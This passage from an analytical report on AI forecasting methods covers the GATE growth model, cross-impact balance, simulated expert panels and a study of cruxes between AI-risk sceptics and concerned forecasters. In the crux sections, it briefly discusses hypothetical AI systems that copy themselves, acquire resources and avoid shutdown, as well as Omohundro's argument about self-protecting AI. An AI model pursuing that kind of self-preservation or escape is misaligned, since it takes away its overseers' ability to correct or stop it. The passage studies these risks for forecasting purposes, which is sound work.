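In a conditional forecast, the economist uses the engineer's answer, but the economist's answer never goes back to the engineer. It matters to the engineer's forecast because a richer economy can buy more chips and train better systems. A joint model puts both fields' assumptions into one set of equations, or one diagram, so that each can affect the other.

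### GATE: from computing power to output and back

In March 2025 the research group Epoch AI published the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. *GATE* (2025), the paper that presents it, describes a loop in which spending on AI buys computing power, computing power lets AI automate more tasks, automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more computing power.

The first part of the model comes from engineering. It tracks "effective compute", the amount of calculation available for AI, adjusted for how well software uses it:

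d*C*/d*t* = *gC* − *δC* + *I* × *H* × *S*

*C* is effective compute, *g* is the rate at which software improves, and *δ* is the rate at which chips wear out or become obsolete, about 30% a year. The last term is new capacity: the money spent on chips (*I*), times the calculations each dollar buys (*H*), times the value of each calculation with current software (*S*). Better software makes existing chips more useful, while better hardware helps only when somebody buys it. If software doubled in efficiency every year, effective compute would grow even without new chips. Research spending raises *H* and *S*, up to physical limits. Buying chips very quickly costs more per chip because factories take about two years to build.

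The second part estimates automation from computing power. Epoch AI ranks all the tasks in the economy from easiest to hardest for AI and assumes that each tenfold increase in the computing power behind the best system adds the same number of percentage points to the share of tasks AI can do. As an invented example, suppose that AI can do 10% of tasks until a training run reaches 10³⁰ calculations, and all of them at 10³⁶. Each tenfold increase then adds 15 points, so a run of 10³³ calculations brings the share to 55%.

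Computing power that isn't used for training goes to running copies of the finished systems. Epoch AI divides the computing power assigned to a task by the amount needed to match one person to get the number of "digital workers" on that task, then adds these to the human workers.

The third part is standard economics:

output = *A* × *W*^(1 − *a* − *m*) × *K*^*a* × *F*^*m*

*W* is the combined work of people and digital workers, *K* is buildings and machines, *F* is land and natural resources, and *A* is general technology, which Epoch AI holds fixed. The exponents *a* and *m* set how much *K* and *F* matter. To calculate *W*, Epoch AI raises the amount of labour on each task to the power *ρ*, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/*ρ*. When *ρ* is negative, extra labour on one task cannot fully make up for a shortage on another.

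How far *W* can rise depends heavily on *ρ*. If AI supplies unlimited digital workers for a share *s* of tasks and every human worker moves to the remaining ones, *W* can rise to at most (1 − *s*)^(1/*ρ* − 1) times its original level. As *ρ* becomes more negative, this limit approaches 1 ÷ (1 − *s*), the bottleneck formula from the example of the radiologists. The table compares the limits from that formula with those from Epoch AI's default *ρ* of −0.65.

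| Share of tasks automated | Strict bottleneck | GATE's default | GATE's default if displaced workers cannot change tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 5.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 345 times | 34 times |

A "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker, completes the loop by dividing output among consumption, chips, research and ordinary investment. The planner tries to maximize the total benefit from consumption over time, giving less weight to later consumption.

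### What GATE predicts, and what economists dispute

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025), two of the model's developers, report that growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. The default settings produce world growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. The model's planner would also have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output.

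Epoch AI's model includes three optional assumptions that slow growth: developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and displaced workers cannot change tasks. With all three switched on, the world economy still grows by 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks. The first two together cut initial investment only from 24% of world output to 15%.

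Nobody invested close to that much in 2025. Potlogea and Ho suggest that the world may be investing too little, but say they cannot identify the main reason for the gap. An error in the model seems at least as likely. The brakes remove only part of the excess, and Epoch AI left out the time firms need to adopt AI and the robots that physical tasks would require. In its launch announcement, *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI recommends treating the results as a qualitative description, and it tells users of the online version that the outputs are conditional forecasts, not its own predictions.

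The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discussed the model in a podcast episode, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Before examining the details, both put the chance of growth that fast in 2027 at around one in a thousand. Benzell objected that a single *ρ* for the whole economy treats every pair of tasks as equally substitutable, including trimming hedges and driving a bus. He also found no justification for the shape of the curve linking computing power to automation, or for the assumption that AI has already automated 10% of tasks. Epoch AI does explain the 10% in the paper, saying it chose the value that makes the model's spending on computing match actual spending. This fits the model to the present but doesn't measure how many tasks AI can do.

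Epoch AI also published a favourable review by the economist Ben Golub, who thinks that *ρ* should change as AI improves. A system that does routine work for experienced staff makes them more valuable, but a better one might supervise or replace them. He also points out that AI companies do not pay for harms such as accidents with weapons or political instability, so they could invest too much as well as too little. GATE's research brake covers only underinvestment.

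Some AI researchers have the opposite complaint. The model holds general technology fixed, so AI cannot speed up research in medicine or materials, and software cannot improve itself rapidly without more hardware. Potlogea and Ho count criticism from both sides as a reason to take the results seriously. This is a weak argument because errors in opposite directions can differ in size. In a review of its year's work, Epoch AI says that its researchers or others still need to calibrate GATE with real-world data.

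### Diagrams of arguments and causes

Many claims about AI have no agreed equation relating them, but a diagram can still show how they depend on one another. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project drew one for the debate about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes how the team built on Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's earlier diagram of the main disagreements, using an extensive literature review and discussions with experts.

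The team planned the work in two stages. They would first map the hypotheses and the links between them, then collect probabilities from experts and use software to calculate the consequences. The parts of the map follow the steps of the debate, covering what human and animal intelligence suggest about machines, the routes to high-level machine intelligence, how suddenly AI might improve, whether training could give a system goals that nobody intended, and how much safety research would help. By 2022, an initial version of the software could take probability estimates.

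With the map, an engineer's estimate about training could affect a conclusion about catastrophe without the engineer having to give an opinion on catastrophe. But the calculation works only for people who accept the boxes and arrows. Like the respondents who rejected the question about digital minds, someone who thinks a concept in one of the boxes is confused can't honestly enter a number.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone's *Artificial Canaries* (2021) describes a method for finding early warning signs, or "canaries", of developments in AI. Experts first choose a development worth watching for and list the milestones that might lead to it. They then draw a causal graph together, with an arrow from each milestone to those it would make easier. A milestone with many outgoing arrows is a good warning sign because reaching it would bring several others closer. Cremer and Whittlestone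 illustrate the method with high-level machine intelligence and with harmful effects of language models.

In the invented example of the automated debt claim, an engineer might list reliable reading of court files as a milestone. A lawyer might add the first insurance policy that covers an AI system's mistakes. That policy would make firms more willing to buy and lawmakers more willing to relax the rules, so the graph would have an arrow from the policy to each of these effects. An engineer working alone would probably have left the policy out. The groups at Threshold 2030 drew similar diagrams for the economy. However, a causal graph does not show how large an effect is or which combinations of developments could last.

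### Cross-impact balance

Cross-impact balance, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published in 2006, adds rough estimates of how strongly factors affect one another. Experts choose the factors that matter and give each a few possible states. They then score how much each state of one factor helps or hinders each state of another, usually from −3 to +3. A computer searches for combinations in which every factor is in the state that the others favour most.

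This example uses three factors with two states each: AI capability grows fast or slowly, regulation is strict or light, and public trust is high or low. An invented panel has agreed on the scores below. A factor's two states always get opposite scores, so a +1 for strict regulation means a −1 for light regulation.

| If this is true | Fast capability | Strict regulation | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
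| Capability grows fast | | +1 | +2 |
| Capability grows slowly | | −1 | −2 |
| Regulation is strict | −1 | | +1 |
| Regulation is light | +1 | | −1 |
| Trust is high | +2 | −2 | |
| Trust is low | −2 | +2 | |

The panel thinks that fast progress raises trust because people like useful products, and that distrust leads voters to demand strict rules. To test a combination, add up the scores each factor receives from the other two. With fast capability, light regulation and high trust:

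- fast capability receives +1 from light regulation and +2 from high trust, a total of +3
- strict regulation receives +1 from fast capability and −2 from high trust, a total of −1, so light regulation has +1
- high trust receives +2 from fast capability and −1 from light regulation, a total of +1

Every factor is in its favoured state, so the combination is consistent. If regulation were strict instead, its total would still be −1 and the panel's scores would still favour light regulation. The only other consistent combination of the eight is slow capability, strict regulation and low trust.

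Now suppose a sociologist persuades the panel that fast progress lowers trust, because people associate it with layoffs and cyberattacks. Fast capability now scores −2 for high trust and slow capability +2, and the other scores stay the same. With this one disputed judgement changed, none of the eight combinations is consistent, where two were before. If the model starts with fast capability, light regulation and high trust, trust falls first. Low trust then slows capability and brings strict rules, which lets trust recover. High trust brings back light rules and fast progress, and the cycle repeats.

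The Government Office for Science did something similar by hand when it cut its 32 combinations to 13. Cross-impact balance makes the reasons for each exclusion explicit, but it gives no probabilities, and a consistent combination may still be unlikely.

### One AI system playing every expert

Scoring takes a lot of time. With 15 factors of three states each, a panel has to agree on 1,890 scores. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) had one language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, do the scoring by playing five experts on Germany's energy transition to 2050. The experts covered policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the European context. Ross and Ross instructed the characters to argue and not to agree too quickly, but the characters had to settle on one answer for each item.

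The model chose the 15 factors, their states and the scores. Ross and Ross then ran the calculation 10,000 times with random disturbances. Next, the same model played ten stakeholders, including an industry representative and an environmentalist, who picked one path to 2050. Finally, it played three modellers who turned that path into numbers. A reader can look up the stated reason for any score in the transcripts, which exceed 250,000 words.

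Some features of the chosen path came from chance rather than reasoning. For example, climate policy tightens in 2045 because of a random draw in that run, which in turn changes the carbon price. The study shows that the procedure runs and produces usable inputs. But Ross and Ross did not compare the results with those of a human panel, so the study offers no evidence that the simulated experts' scores resemble those of real experts.

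Five characters played by one model are also unlikely to supply five independent views. If the errors of *n* forecasters have a correlation of *r*, their average is equivalent to that of *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasters. With five characters and a correlation of 0.9, which is a guess, that is about 1.1 forecasters. Metaculus ran two small, informal tests of giving a forecasting model several personalities and found little or no improvement. Successful forecasting bots usually combine several forecasts instead, and some add models from different companies because their errors overlap less. Ross and Ross mention a "council" of different models as an option, though even those models probably learned from much of the same text.

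A single good forecaster can still be useful, and AI systems have become good forecasters. On ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the best AI system in October 2025 had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better), and many systems already beat the typical member of the public. In the Metaculus Cup of spring 2026, a bot using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants. That rank somewhat overstates its performance, because it also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

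Teams of top human forecasters beat teams of the best bots in all four quarterly comparisons that Metaculus ran between mid-2024 and mid-2025, although one margin was small enough to be due to chance. Metaculus's top forecasters were still ahead of individual bots in May 2026. Simple extrapolations suggest AI will catch up in about November 2026 on ForecastBench and June 2027 on Metaculus. Much stronger models have come out since the spring, so the best systems may have caught up already.

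These tests mostly use questions that resolve within months, so they provide little evidence of how well a model can score the effect of public trust on regulation over 25 years. A model has no more feedback on such long-term effects than human experts do.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Participants were interested in using AI systems as simulated experts because few people know both AI and a field such as biological weapons. But Jackson and colleagues warn of circularity when the subject is AI, since the systems estimating the risk share their design with the systems being assessed. A model that could tell what an estimate was for might also bias its answers.

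### Open problems in modelling AI risk

The workshop focused on cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks that use AI, and on some ways of losing control of AI systems. Modellers usually break such an event into steps and estimate a probability for each. Most then treat the steps as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. Suppose an attack has three steps and an AI system has a 50% chance of being good enough to help with each. The chance that it can help with all three is 12.5% if the steps are independent, but 50% if one underlying skill decides them all.

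Estimating how the steps depend on one another soon becomes impractical, because five steps form 10 pairs and ten steps form 45. Bayesian networks, diagrams that attach conditional probabilities to arrows, can represent some of these links. Standard Bayesian networks cannot contain loops, so they cannot easily represent an attacker and a defender who keep responding to each other.

Another problem is that modellers can study only some of the ways a disaster might happen, so their totals are often lower limits. A lower limit can help a government choose between two protective measures, but it is a poor basis for declaring a system safe.

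Nobody can check the final answer either, because the catastrophes have not happened. As partial checks, participants proposed varying each input to see whether the conclusion changes, and testing single steps in experiments, for example by measuring how much an AI system helps novice hackers complete a challenge. Jackson and colleagues also expect the field to need several models with different structures. If the models' estimates of the expected damage differ but the same safeguard ranks first in all of them, a government can act on the ranking.

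Some open questions concern institutions. Participants thought no organisation should both provide services to an AI developer and audit its models. They also wanted modellers to record the evidence behind each assumption, so that someone could update the joint model when, say, a more capable AI system came out.

### What becomes visible, and what drops out

The main advantage of a joint model is that people can find the assumption they reject. Benzell could criticize GATE's single *ρ* because Epoch AI had published it, and anyone who shares his doubts can change it in the online version and see how the results change. A panellist who writes only "3% growth" may be relying on an equally doubtful assumption that nobody can see. Golub similarly says that written equations give economists a starting point for argument.

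The main disadvantage of a joint model is that it tends to leave out anything without a number. *GATE* lists rules that could prevent the automation of occupations such as lawyers and judges among the things to add in later versions. Users can model a tax on chips or a cap on the size of training runs, but not legal limits on which tasks AI may do. In the debt-claim example, a similar omission, leaving out the lawyer, raised the joint forecast from 21% to 35%.

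Law is fairly easy to add back to the model if someone asks a lawyer the right question, such as what share of tasks the law will reserve for people. Suppose the answer is 5%. Under the strict bottleneck formula, combined work could never exceed 20 times its present level. With GATE's default *ρ*, the limit would be about 2,000 times. Whether the lawyer's answer matters therefore depends on *ρ*, which economists have to supply, and neither the lawyer nor the economists would discover this by working alone.

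Fairness is harder to include. The planner in GATE maximises the consumption of a single representative household, so the model cannot represent inequality. It would treat the concentration of wealth that economists forecast after rapid progress the same as an equal outcome with the same total. Modellers could add several households, but they would still have to decide how much a gain to a poor household counts relative to a gain to a rich one. Ross and Ross expressed such value judgements as numerical weights that their simulated stakeholders gave to equity, cost and feasibility. Readers can inspect these weights, but a language model chose them without input from German households or trade unions.

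## Disagreement: finding the questions that would settle it

A joint model can show people which assumption they reject, but not what evidence would change their minds. To find that evidence, an organiser looks for a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's forecast on a larger matter. In the example of the automated debt claim, suppose the economist would raise her estimate from 50% to 80% if insurers began to cover an AI system's mistakes. Whether insurers will do so is a crux for her, but not for the engineer, who is forecasting only whether the system works.

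People on opposite sides of a dispute can search for cruxes together, which is a form of adversarial collaboration. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe adversarial collaboration as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests. Two camps that disagree about whether AI will destroy humanity can't run an experiment to find out, but they can work out which events of the next few years would make them more or less worried.

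### Eight weeks of argument

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report on an attempt to find such questions in April and May 2023. They recruited 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined this strictly, as either human extinction or at least a million years in which the population stays below one million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year.

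The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. They had all taken part in a 2022 tournament in which four months of discussion did not materially move either side, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had recommended or approved the experts among them.

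The sceptics began by reading the case for worrying about AI. The two groups then argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. On the calls they summarised each other's views and tried to think of cruxes. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions to answer in about ten minutes each, and four into questions to answer in about an hour. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers used those answers to calculate the chance of catastrophe if the event did not happen.

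After eight weeks, the median sceptic had moved from 0.10% to 0.12% and the median concerned participant from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because of how seriously governments and the public were taking AI risk after the release of GPT-4 that spring.

### Measuring a crux

Some events would change a forecaster's mind completely but will almost certainly not happen. Others will probably happen but would teach her little. Rosenberg and colleagues use a measure called value of information, which takes both considerations into account. It relies on the logarithmic score, under which a forecaster earns the logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happened. Like the Brier score, it rewards people for saying what they believe. If the right probability is *x* and she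 announces *y*, her average loss is

*D*(*x*, *y*) = *x* log(*x*/*y*) + (1 − *x*) log((1 − *x*)/(1 − *y*))

Call the possible crux *C* and the catastrophe *U*. The value of information is the improvement she expects in her score for *U* from learning the answer to *C* first:

VOI = P(*C*) × *D*(P(*U* if *C*), P(*U*)) + P(not *C*) × *D*(P(*U* if not *C*), P(*U*))

In Rosenberg and colleagues' example, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that AI systems will copy themselves and avoid shutdown by 2030. If they do, she will raise her forecast to 28%, and if they do not, she will lower it to 15.7%. With logarithms to base 10, the value of information is 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00266, or about 0.0045. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would have a value of 0.217, so this question gives her about 2% of that maximum. That is about as good as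 the best questions were for the typical concerned participant.

A second measure, value of discrimination, covers two people at once. If their forecasts are *a* and *b*, the gap between them is *D*(*a*, *b*) + *D*(*b*, *a*). The measure compares this gap with the one to expect once they know the answer:

VOD = gap now − [*q* × gap if *C* happens + (1 − *q*) × gap if it does not]

Here *q* is a compromise between their two probabilities for *C*, calculated from the geometric mean of their odds. A positive result means the answer should bring them closer together, and a negative result means it should drive them apart.

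The question that did best on this measure was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
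| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of catastrophe if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The compromise probability is 22.17%. The formula gives a gap of 0.493 now and an expected gap of 0.466 after the crux resolves, about 5% smaller. Rosenberg and colleagues apply that percentage to the 22.7-point gap and conclude that the crux would close about 1.2 points of it. Averaging the gaps in the last column directly gives 1.0 points.

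This small gain comes from using Blake's 15% probability that METR will find these abilities, rather than Yael's 31.5%. With Yael's probability, the average gap after the answer is 22.7 points, the same as today, because if she expected the answer to lower her forecast on average, she should lower it now. The gap shrinks only if METR is less likely to find these abilities than she thinks. With Blake's probability, it falls to 20.9 points. The measure therefore gives higher scores to questions on which the sceptic expects reassuring news that the concerned person would accept.

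The same reasoning explains the question that would divide the groups most, which is whether three of five named researchers in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) will say by 2030 that they have halved their estimates of the probability of catastrophe. This time the event is good news, and the sceptics doubt that it will happen. If it doesn't, the concerned participants will become more worried and the gap between the groups will grow.

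### What would change their minds

The table gives each group's median answers to some of the questions. The unconditional medians were about 25% for the concerned participants and 0.1% for the sceptics.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: catastrophe if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: catastrophe if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
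| Three of five alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| US economic growth averages 4% or more | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The question about alignment researchers' estimates gave the median concerned participant 2.4% of the possible information and the median sceptic none. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this is just deference. A sceptic who learns that superforecasters have become worried would infer that something worrying has happened. If so, the anonymity of a Delphi study also hides useful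 evidence about who has changed their mind.

Even a perfect forecast of economic growth would not settle the disagreement. Faster growth in the 2020s would not change the median forecast in either group. The two groups gave very different chances, 43% and 2%, that growth would exceed 15% a year at some point before 2070. But if it did, ten of the 22 participants would be more worried about AI, eight would be less worried, and four would not change their forecasts. Some thought such growth would show that people can control very powerful systems, while others thought it would show that those systems were becoming dangerous.

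### Poor engagement and short-term expectations

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement. One was that the groups had not engaged properly with each other. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. At the end, each side summarised the other's best arguments, and the summaries mostly matched what the other side had written. Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate" evidence against the explanation in their own summary and "strong" evidence in their conclusion.

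"Moderate" seems right. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the concerned participants began the list of their own arguments with the claim that humanity's survival requires many things to go right, but the sceptics' version of the list did not include it. The sceptics may have missed the argument that mattered most to the other side.

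Different expectations about what would happen by 2030 also explained little of the disagreement. Even when Rosenberg and colleagues picked the most informative question for each participant, the median question captured only 5% of the possible information in the concerned group and 10% among the sceptics. Part of the reason is that someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that forecast to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Nobody asked what participants would think if several alarming things happened together, which could matter much more than any one of them.

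The answers may also be unreliable. One question was about two incidents by 2030 in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. The concerned participants' median forecast of catastrophe after such incidents was 37% when they had ten minutes to answer and 17% when they had an hour, which was lower than their forecast without any incidents. Most of them also said that new AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts, but three of them lowered theirs during the project because of political reactions to AI.

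Even the best crux leaves room for argument about wording. A reader of the summary that the Forecasting Research Institute posted on the forum LessWrong asked what avoiding shutdown "in the wild" means. It could mean renting servers from several companies, so that copies of the AI system survive when one company switches it off. It could also mean breaking into secure computing centres, which the reader thought would take a team of human engineers. If METR reported the first ability, both camps could claim that the question had gone their way.

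### A century or a thousand years

Both groups expected AI to surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned participants. They disagreed about what would follow. The median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the sceptics. This question is hard to interpret because it is unclear whether people who freely follow the advice of loyal AI systems count as displaced.

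The sceptics' reasons for such a late date mostly concern adoption. They thought a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful systems or find them too expensive. Superforecasters with no special training in economics had arrived at the same bottlenecks that economists identify.

The groups' median forecasts were much closer when the organisers asked about a wider range of harms from AI over a longer period. These harms included human extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in people's average rating of their own lives to below 4 out of 10.

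| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to about 40%, not 30%, because medians of separate answers need not add up.)

The concerned participants evidently think the matter will be decided this century, while the sceptics spread the danger over the whole millennium. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as substantial evidence that the groups differ in their long-term expectations. It does show that the sceptics are not complacent, and one of them called a 1% risk high. But how closely the groups agree depends partly on the measure. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's median of 20% is about 170 times the sceptics'. For the wider harms by the same date, their median is less than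 five times as high, so as a ratio, most of the convergence comes from widening the definition. In percentage points, however, the wider definition increases the gap from 20 to 27, and it shrinks to 10 only when the period extends to a thousand years. Most of the evidence on forecasting skill comes from questions about the next two years, so it gives no reason to trust anyone's estimate for 2800.

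### Base rates and long arguments

The remaining explanation is that the groups disagree about how to reason. As one concerned participant described it, sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned participants do the same with the things that must go right for it to survive.

This can make a large difference, as an example with invented numbers shows. If a catastrophe requires four separate failures, each with an 18% chance, its probability is 0.18⁴, or about 0.1%. If survival requires three separate successes, each with a 91% chance, its probability is 0.91³, or about 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of catastrophe. The two estimates of catastrophe, 0.1% and 25%, match the two groups' starting medians, and every step in both calculations looks cautious. Both calculations also assume that the steps are independent, which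 is as doubtful here as in models of attacks that use AI.

The sceptics also relied more on base rates. In their experience, the world usually changes slowly, technologies take a long time to spread, and theories about the future seldom turn out to be right. The concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical reasoning with several steps, such as Steve Omohundro's argument about AI systems that protect themselves.

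These look like professional habits. Superforecasters earn their reputation on questions that mostly resolve within months, where base rates work well. AI safety researchers study an event that has never happened, so they have little besides argument to go on. LEAP panellists from different fields gave similar forecasts when they all had the same data on the same question, and habits of reasoning probably matter most where such data are lacking. But the study by Rosenberg and colleagues cannot show that training is the cause. They also mention personality and social incentives as possible explanations, and they noticed that the sceptics were more likely to meet deadlines.

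The concerned participants also had a base rate, that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others, as happened to large mammals on most continents after humans appeared. One of them lowered her forecast after learning more about how often this had happened. An ecologist could have supplied that figure on the first day. Some of the apparent clash of worldviews may be a disagreement about which past cases resemble AI, and specialists in those cases can help resolve it.

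Readers of the summary on the Effective Altruism Forum argued over whether the concerned group's trust in theory is a weakness. One pointed out that nobody has ever built an AI system more capable than people in every respect, so sceptics can appeal to the historical record. Anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory to explain why the future will be different. On this view, the concerned group makes long theoretical arguments because its position requires them, not because it prefers theory.

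Another reader accepted the explanation but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, however good the reason for making them. The reader thought that if such an argument doesn't persuade intelligent people with a record of accurate forecasts, its supporters should take that as a strong sign that it isn't good enough. The reader added that people who work on AI safety have more to lose by changing their minds, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history.

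The reply is persuasive about the average long argument. Leo Szilard's reasoning about nuclear chain reactions correctly predicted a break with the past, but nobody has counted the equally clever theories that came to nothing. The reply is weaker about this case, because a record on questions lasting a few months is little evidence of who is right about 2100. A third reader suggested the better test of checking whether the concerned participants also trust long arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to.

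### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

A second pair of opponents had a similar difficulty. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* and the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, appeared in April 2025. The essay argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. That July, members of both teams spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. The researcher Nicholas Carlini, who also attended, then drafted a joint statement, which the two teams revised until it represented their views. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists eleven points of agreement.

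Much of the agreement depends on the statement's definition of "strong AGI" as systems that learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. Both teams accept that AI will be a normal technology until such systems exist, and that the results will not be normal at all if companies build and deploy them within a decade. The dispute is therefore largely about whether and how soon strong AGI will arrive, although it had looked like one about AI's effects.

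The teams also agreed that AI would soon match human experts on most existing tests but might still fail to book a flight in 2029. They share several policy views that a government could act on without knowing which team is right. Both want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more expertise in government. Both oppose giving AI systems control of critical infrastructure and think that a secret, rapid improvement in AI would be dangerous.

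A forecast can be wrong even when opponents agree on it. The statement predicted that in early 2029 AI would probably still be unable to discover new science on its own. By the end of 2026, AI systems had proved several famous conjectures in mathematics, which makes that prediction look too cautious.

The deeper disagreement is about whether AI can speed up its own development. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls the difference "paradigmatic". It predicts that AI systems will begin improving themselves within two to ten years and become capable enough to overcome the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI needs feedback from real use, which laboratory improvements cannot replace. A guide to their position in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, includes a section on why a middle ground between the two views is hard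 to find.

But they write that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does achieve such self-improvement, which is close to a crux. When the joint statement appeared in November 2025, the three *AI 2027* authors who signed it had median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. A year later their group, the AI Futures Project, shortened its forecasts sharply. Everyone who wrote the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. A question that in July 2025 seemed too distant to test may therefore have an answer within a year or two. If 2027 passes without such a system, the AI Futures Project will have to explain why.

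### What choosing opponents does to the result

Rosenberg and colleagues chose people because they disagreed, so the gap between the two groups' medians reflects the recruitment rules and doesn't show how far apart AI experts are in general. Someone who gave AI a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe fit neither group's target. People in the middle might have found many more of the questions informative, because they are neither nearly certain that AI is safe nor committed to a detailed story of disaster.

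The sceptics were also unusually hard to persuade, since the 2022 tournament had already failed to worry them. The concerned participants were recommended for their ability to explain their side clearly, which favours people who have spent years defending it. The small shifts among these 22 people are therefore weak evidence about whether a debate would change the mind of an economist who has never thought about the subject.

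Adversarial collaborations do not always end this way. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave answers classed as complicated. Those scholars could usually run a study and look at the results, whereas the participants in the AI project had only each other's arguments and a few weeks of news.

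*The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, a critique of forecasting research, credits the project with doing better than other exercises because it lists cruxes and measures how much of the disagreement they explain. But it also calls for an account of the model of the world behind the numbers. In the answers about economic growth, for example, participants could agree that growth was 15% and draw opposite conclusions from it. A list of probabilities does not show where their reasoning divides, but a causal diagram that both sides had drawn together might.

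Choosing participants because they disagree also makes it impossible to separate the effect of a person's field from that of her opinion, because nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters and the concerned group were mostly people who work on AI risk. An organiser who wanted to study the effect of disciplines could pair a superforecaster with a safety researcher who gives the same forecast, say 5%, and ask each of them for cruxes. If their lists differed as much as the two groups' lists did in 2023, the difference would come from how they reason and whom they trust, since they would agree about the size of the risk.

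## Accuracy: whether mixed panels forecast better

Combining the forecasts of two people who reason differently can improve accuracy, even if neither persuades the other, because their mistakes may partly cancel. This section uses simple algebra to show when this happens, then uses AI forecasts that have come due to show how much it has helped.

### When averaging helps

Suppose several forecasters estimate a quantity whose true value is *T*. Forecaster *i* says *f*ᵢ, and the average of all the forecasts is *m*. Then

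(*m* − *T*)² = average of (*f*ᵢ − *T*)² − average of (*f*ᵢ − *m*)²

The left side is the squared error of the group's average. The first term on the right is the average squared error of the individuals, and the last term is the variance of their forecasts. Each person's error is the difference between their forecast and the group's average, plus the difference between that average and the truth. Squaring this sum and averaging over the group gives the formula. The cross terms vanish because differences from an average add up to zero.

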